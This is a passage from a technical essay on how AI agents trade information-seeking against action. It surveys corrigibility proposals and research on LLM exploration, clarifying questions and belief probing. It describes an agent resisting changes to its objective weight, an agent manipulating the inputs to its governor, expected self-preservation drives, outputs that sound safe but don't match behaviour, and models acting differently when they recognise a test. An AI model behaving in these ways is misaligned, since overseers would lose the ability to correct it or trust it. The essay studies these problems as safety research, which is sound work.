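According to the post, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. The machine with fault C is a small example of this, because an agent that considers only A and B won't discover C however much it tests. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that something similar could happen with goals for a deeper reason. If some human values can't be measured on a common scale, no single utility function is right, and an agent that is only unsure which one is right doesn't allow for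 that possibility. Russell's reply is strong if the designers' hypotheses include something very close to the truth, but neither side has shown whether they would.

Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the agent's aims in strict order, with obeying a shutdown command and keeping the switch working above the task. Deference then acts like a hard constraint, which no amount of task reward or information can outweigh. Nayebi proves an exact guarantee for a single step, and a later theorem extends it to many steps and to agents that create other agents, with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be fully correctable without benefiting people, and the reverse. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's idea that training an AI to defer and penalising it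 for avoiding shutdown could make deference stable, which it calls plausible but does not prove.

### Who may change the weight

The weight is part of the agent's objective, so an agent may resist having it changed for the same reason that it may resist shutdown. Suppose an agent repairs many machines with β = 10, and its owner wants to lower β to 1. At 10, it tests each machine until one answer leads by two readings. At 1, it tests once. By the agent's present objective, the two futures compare as follows:

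| Later weight | Payoff per machine | Information per machine (nats) | Value per machine at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.627 | 6.76 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.368 | 4.28 |

The owner gains 0.11 per machine from the change, but the change makes each later machine worth 2.48 less under the present objective. If the agent could block the change and its planning took later machines into account, it would have a reason to block it.

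A one-step agent has no reason to resist changes to its settings, because its score ignores everything after the next action. Resistance requires planning ahead, which also lets an agent do without an information term. A designer who replaces a crude weight with better planning therefore removes one source of bad exploration but should check more carefully whether the agent can affect its own settings. The same check is needed when a governor adjusts the weight, β, automatically. An agent that could foresee the adjustment might influence the governor's inputs, for example by avoiding observations that would lower its measured uncertainty and so lower β.

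The people responsible for what the agent does should decide whether to change the weight, and a governor should move it only within limits they set. Storing those limits where the agent can't alter them is sensible, but it works only as long as the agent finds no way around it. Another option is to make the agent indifferent to changes in the weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work that tried this for shutdown, but an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the off switch working. In the assistance-game approach, the agent would assume that people know the right weight better than it does, and would take their attempt to change it as evidence that the old value was wrong. That gives the agent a reason to accept the change, as long as it thinks people know something about the weight that it doesn't.

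### Separating the knower from the actor

A more radical option is to build a system that has beliefs but takes no actions to fulfil goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would represent uncertainty explicitly. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system could speed up scientific research and act as a guardrail for AI agents that others build anyway.

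For the broken machine, a Scientist AI would report that fault A has a probability of 90%, that a second test would yield 0.146 nats of information, and that a stress test has a 5% chance of wrecking the machine. Someone else would decide what to do. The Scientist AI needs no β because it does not trade information against results, and changing someone else's weight would not frustrate any goal of its own. As a guardrail, it could supply the risk estimate that the hard constraint needs, and it would have nothing to gain by understating the risk.

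Separating the knower from the actor doesn't remove the trade-off, because some knowledge comes only from experiments, and whoever chooses them has to weigh information against harm. If a program automatically ran whatever experiment the knower rated most informative, the two together would form a pure information-seeking agent, with the dangers already described for a maximally curious AI. Separation helps only if the actor has its own limits or a person chooses the experiments. A guardrail would also have to recognise harms that are absent from its training data, which is fault C. Bengio and colleagues propose this research and argue for it, but they don't demonstrate that a highly capable system of this kind would stay non-agentic.

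### Active inference in plain language

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) tries to make an agent's objective readable. Active inference agents usually store their beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers. Wen would have a large language model write them as sentences, with separate statements of what the agent expects to see, how its actions change things, what it prefers and what it assumes at the start. Agents would work in a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each level passing preferences down to the next. An error at a lower level could spread only if a higher level approved it.

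The agents would choose plans by reasoning in words about expected free energy. Each agent would rank its options twice, first by information gain and pragmatic value and then by risk and ambiguity, and repeat this until the two rankings agreed. The two formulas are mathematically equal, so a disagreement would mean the agent had made a reasoning mistake. Agreement would not show that the agent's preferences were good, since both formulas use the same preferences.

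Wen argues that active inference agents are naturally cautious because they avoid surprise, and that this makes them more willing to accept correction. But whether an agent is cautious depends on what it prefers, as the dark-room debate showed, and information can still outweigh harm because expected free energy adds the two together. Suppose the designer gives a wrecked machine a preference probability of one in a billion. A 5% chance of wrecking it then adds only about 1 nat to the expected free energy. A preference probability of zero would make the penalty infinite, but then every action with any chance of wrecking the machine would be equally unacceptable. The designer would again need a threshold outside the sum to set a usable limit.

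Written preferences might still help people notice a bad goal, provided the sentences actually govern the agent's behaviour. Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding responses that don't match what they do, and this design could have the same problem. Wen also expects agents built this way to develop strategies for securing resources and preserving themselves, and relies on readable preferences and records to keep these in check. Wen proposes using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to test how agents respond to correction mid-task and whether their preferences drift. Wen has not run these tests, and describes the work as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical.

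## Test the balance in a running agent

Every method for setting the weight assumes something about the payoffs, the horizon or the agent's model, so a designer still has to check how the finished agent behaves. The designer should log the information the agent gains and its regret separately. On the broken machine, regret relative to an agent that knew the fault has three parts:

| Agent | Information gained (nats) | Regret from paying for tests | Regret from uncertainty left | Regret from acting against its belief | Total regret |
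|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs blind | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tests once and follows the reading | 0.368 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tests until one answer leads by two readings | 0.627 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Tests once and repairs for A whatever it reads | 0.368 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The agent that ignores its reading gains as much information as the best agent, so its fault appears only in the regret log. When an agent's regret is high, the information log shows whether it looked too little or too much. For longer tasks, *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) similarly divides the reward an agent missed into a part due to poor exploration and a part due to poor use of what it found.

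### Five changes to the task

The designer then changes one feature of the task at a time, tells the agent about the change, and keeps everything else the same:

| Change | Well-balanced agent | Too little information-seeking | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tests once | Repairs blind | Tests again after one reading |
| All payoffs and prices ten times larger or smaller | Same choices | Stops testing when they are larger | Tests more when they are smaller |
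| Serial numbers to read | Ignores them | Doesn't show | Reads them |
| Ten machines with the same fault | Tests until one answer leads by two readings | Still tests once | Tests beyond a lead of two |
| Up to three free tests | Runs two, and the third if they disagree | Leaves useful tests unused | Doesn't show |
| A test that is right half the time | Repairs without testing | Doesn't show | Tests anyway |

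No single change is enough to check the balance, because an agent that never investigates will correctly ignore serial numbers and useless tests, and an agent that investigates everything will correctly use its free tests.

The number of free tests needs a limit. Without a limit, another test would always add a little expected payoff, so even an ideal agent would keep testing and never repair. With up to three tests allowed, the best plan has an expected payoff of 0.944. The one-step agent with β = 1 stops after one test and averages 0.8, although it behaved perfectly in the original task. It stops because it compares the second test's score of 0.146 with the repair's 0.8, as if running the test meant giving up the repair.

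The useless test has zero information gain, so an agent that correctly calculates the gain will reject it at any weight. If the agent runs it anyway, lowering β would not remove the cause. The designer should instead look for a habit of testing, a mistaken belief about the test's accuracy, or a term that rewards surprise.

A designer can also infer a one-step agent's weight by raising the price of the first test until the agent stops running it. If it stops at 0.5, its weight is 0.5 / 0.368 = 1.4. For an agent with no written weight, the same calculation gives the weight it acts as if it had. (A perfect planner would run the first test at any price below 0.8.)

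### Do newer language models still explore too little?

A language-model agent's balance comes from its training and prompt, so the designer has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. The Decoder's *Researchers find LLMs struggle with exploration* reports that researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems in 2024, and that the models did not explore robustly without substantial outside help. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) still described short-sighted, greedy choices as a problem for most models.

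JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested models including the GPT-5 family on three tasks where mediocre solutions are easy to find. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one high, narrow peak. In the other two, it searches a tree of hidden rewards and a logic puzzle. With 48 queries and minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reached 72%, 63% and 78% of the best possible reward on the three tasks. Simple scripted rules, such as sampling widely, then searching near the best point, reached 97%, 96% and 84%.

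Larger budgets helped GPT-5 mini much less than they helped the scripted rules, so it did poorly on a version of the horizon test. More reasoning did not reliably help either. On the hidden curve, GPT-5 mini reached 77% with minimal reasoning and 58% with medium reasoning.

More recent models can also fail in the other direction. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory with a budget of 60 measurements. A model could use each measurement to test a new candidate or to take another noisy reading of an old one, and at the end it picked one candidate. Only the researchers knew the candidates' true values, the highest of which was 8.76. One set of candidates was computer-generated, and another came from data on a protein called GB1, with the names scrambled so that models could not answer from memory.

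| Agent | Generated set: share re-tested | Generated set: value of pick | GB1: share re-tested | GB1: value of pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule that guesses | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
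| Scripted rule with a simple model | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

On the generated set, every model picked a worse candidate than either scripted rule did. Karim and Keon gave the guessing rule an advantage by tuning it after the runs, but they did not do this for the rule with a simple model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found good candidates but often picked one because of a single lucky reading. The three models that did the most re-testing measured too few candidates, but chose almost perfectly among the ones they measured.

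Those three models also failed the useless test: they re-tested between half and nearly all of the time even when readings were exact and a repeat could reveal nothing. They did so because most new candidates they proposed were invalid and they had run short of others worth trying, not because they gave information too much weight. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

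A search through a person's files can be narrow in the same way. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item a person was referring to in conversation. Among the stronger models, 70–92% of failures happened before the agent had come across the right item. Once the agent had come across it, it chose correctly 87–91% of the time. Opus 4.7 searched conservatively and was slightly less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, which searched more broadly.

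The wording of a task can also change the result. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models explore less when the options have informative names. This helps if the names point to the better option and does severe harm if they mislead. A tester should therefore use neutral names or swap the names between runs.

### Ask a question or proceed

Asking a clarifying question gathers information but uses up the user's patience. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, in which a person or a simulated user knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A solver calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing each fact. In one task, a changed price for maltose is worth asking about because it alters the best recipe, while a changed price for glucose syrup is not, because it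 lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged.

To test for distraction, the tasks pair a fact that changes the plan, such as "vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00", with a similar fact that doesn't, such as "vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40". Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

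The twin comparison is a somewhat harsh test of the models, because the solver knows that vehicle 2's deadline is 10:40 and the agent doesn't. A deadline of 9:00 might have changed the plan, so asking about vehicle 2 can be reasonable. The models also miss about half of the facts that do matter, which is harder to excuse.

Simulated users can also make an agent look better at recovering from mistakes than it is. After a wrong plan, 43% of real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated user to behave more like the real people.

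### Searching and thinking after the answer is settled

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across the models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. When one of the models, o4-mini, could search more often, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while it became steadily worse at declining unanswerable questions. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the computation per correct response but left overall accuracy at about 60%.

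These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may make fewer unnecessary searches. Other search agents stop too soon. On SeekBench, a benchmark described in *DoGBench* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

Models can also keep reasoning after they have an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that in five models, 41–52% of the reasoning came after the model had first reached its final answer. Some of this may be worthwhile checking, because further reasoning could have changed the answer. But according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes keep reasoning even when the prompt includes the correct answer or an instruction to answer directly.

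The best rule for stopping a line of reasoning differs between models. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared always continuing with always restarting, and counted how many fewer attempts succeeded under each rule than with the better choice at each point. For Muse Spark 1.2, the average shortfall was 9.74 successes when always continuing and 0.57 when always restarting. For Claude Opus 4.8, always continuing did better, with a shortfall of 2.24 compared with 3.14 for always restarting.

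### What has shifted the balance

In Ding and colleagues' simple experiment with boxes, a small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best policy in 23% of cases by itself and in 94% when the prompt stated how likely each box was to hold the prize. With reasoning switched off, the same information raised the figure only from 11% to 20%. Part of the larger gain is unsurprising, because the best policy depends on probabilities that the unaided model did not have.

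The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks, where the probabilities were estimates. When the model could look up an answer before giving it, its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In a coding task, reinforcement learning alone raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained agent always ran a test before its main code, whatever the relative costs. Training with estimated probabilities in the prompt raised the reward further, to 0.268, and the agent adapted to the costs.

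The right remedy depends on the agent's fault. When Karim and Keon gave models that re-tested too much a list of ten untried candidates each round, the picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 on GB1 improved by more than 3 points. Adding a running summary of past readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, and adding a sentence that gave the model a laboratory role lowered it by at most ten. Using the last round to re-test Gemini 3.1 Pro's leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by picking the wrong one.

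JafariRaviz and colleagues divided the budget among several independent attempts and kept the best result. With four attempts, GPT-5's score in the tree search rose from 63% to 94%, although its score in the logic puzzle fell slightly. They prove that an optimal single attempt would do at least as well as several short ones, so the gain shows how much the model loses by committing early. Periodic summaries that pointed out unexplored areas raised a smaller model's score on the hidden curve from 33% to as much as 62%.

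Training can make an agent explore more or less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured the share of important places and objects that agents discovered when left to explore. For Qwen3-4B, training only on task success lowered this share from 28.5% to 18.8%. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents over several linked episodes, so that discoveries in one could help in the next, and reports that the agents learned to balance exploring with pursuing the goal. *When Greedy Wins* found that agents trained with reinforcement learning generalized better to new kinds of bandit problem than agents trained to imitate examples.

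Designers can also add a rule for stopping. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) found that research agents kept confirming answers they could already have given, so it prompts them to commit to an answer once they have used 70% of their turns, if they have at least two confirmed facts. For clarifying questions, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the expected benefit of the answer with the burden on the user. This method has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide how much the user's effort counts.

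*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores each question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, because models otherwise tend to ask safe, generic questions.

### Estimating what the agent believes

To calculate information gain, an observer needs the agent's belief state, which a language model doesn't provide. The simplest substitute is to ask the model for probabilities. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) did this in games with hidden information. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct beliefs for ideal play. Giving every possibility the same probability would have been 0.34 to 0.35 away. The Qwen and Mistral models' actions agreed with their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but OLMo's did not.

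*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for such reports. If a report contains everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent's action should reveal nothing further about the truth. Suppose an agent reports that faults A and B are equally likely but makes the right repair nine times out of ten. It must be using information it did not report, and an information log based on its reports would be wrong.

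Researchers can also train a probe, a separate program that reads beliefs from a model's internal activity. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. They divided the agent's regret into the loss from acting against its decoded belief and the value of learning the true state. After the model reasoned, the first part fell from 0.47 to 0.27, but the second rose from 0.21 to 0.31.

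The rise doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning made the model less certain. The model could see the whole maze, so it had little to be uncertain about. The probe's accuracy at locating the agent also fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% after it, so some of the apparent uncertainty may come from the probe rather than the model.

A tester can avoid the problem by using tasks where the correct belief can be calculated. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, and separated the loss due to wrong beliefs from the loss due to poor decisions. In one setting, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a regret of 0.029, of which 0.022 came from poor decisions, so more information would have helped it little. With reasoning, its regret fell to 0.005, all of it from wrong beliefs.

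Another option is to judge only the agent's actions, without access to how it decides. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, designed grid maps in which an observer can identify exploration and exploitation errors from the agent's moves. This method works only where the tester knows the map.

### When the model recognises the test

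An agent may also investigate more carefully when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. However, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they judged that they were being observed.

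These studies mostly concern safety behaviour, so they don't establish whether a model runs more searches or asks more questions in a test than in normal use. If the increase is the same in every version of a task, comparisons between versions remain useful, but the absolute amounts will be misleading. A designer can take real tasks from the agent's logs and create versions that change only the price of a search or the number of later decisions. Running the unchanged tasks as well lets the designer check for a test effect by comparing the results with what the agent originally did.
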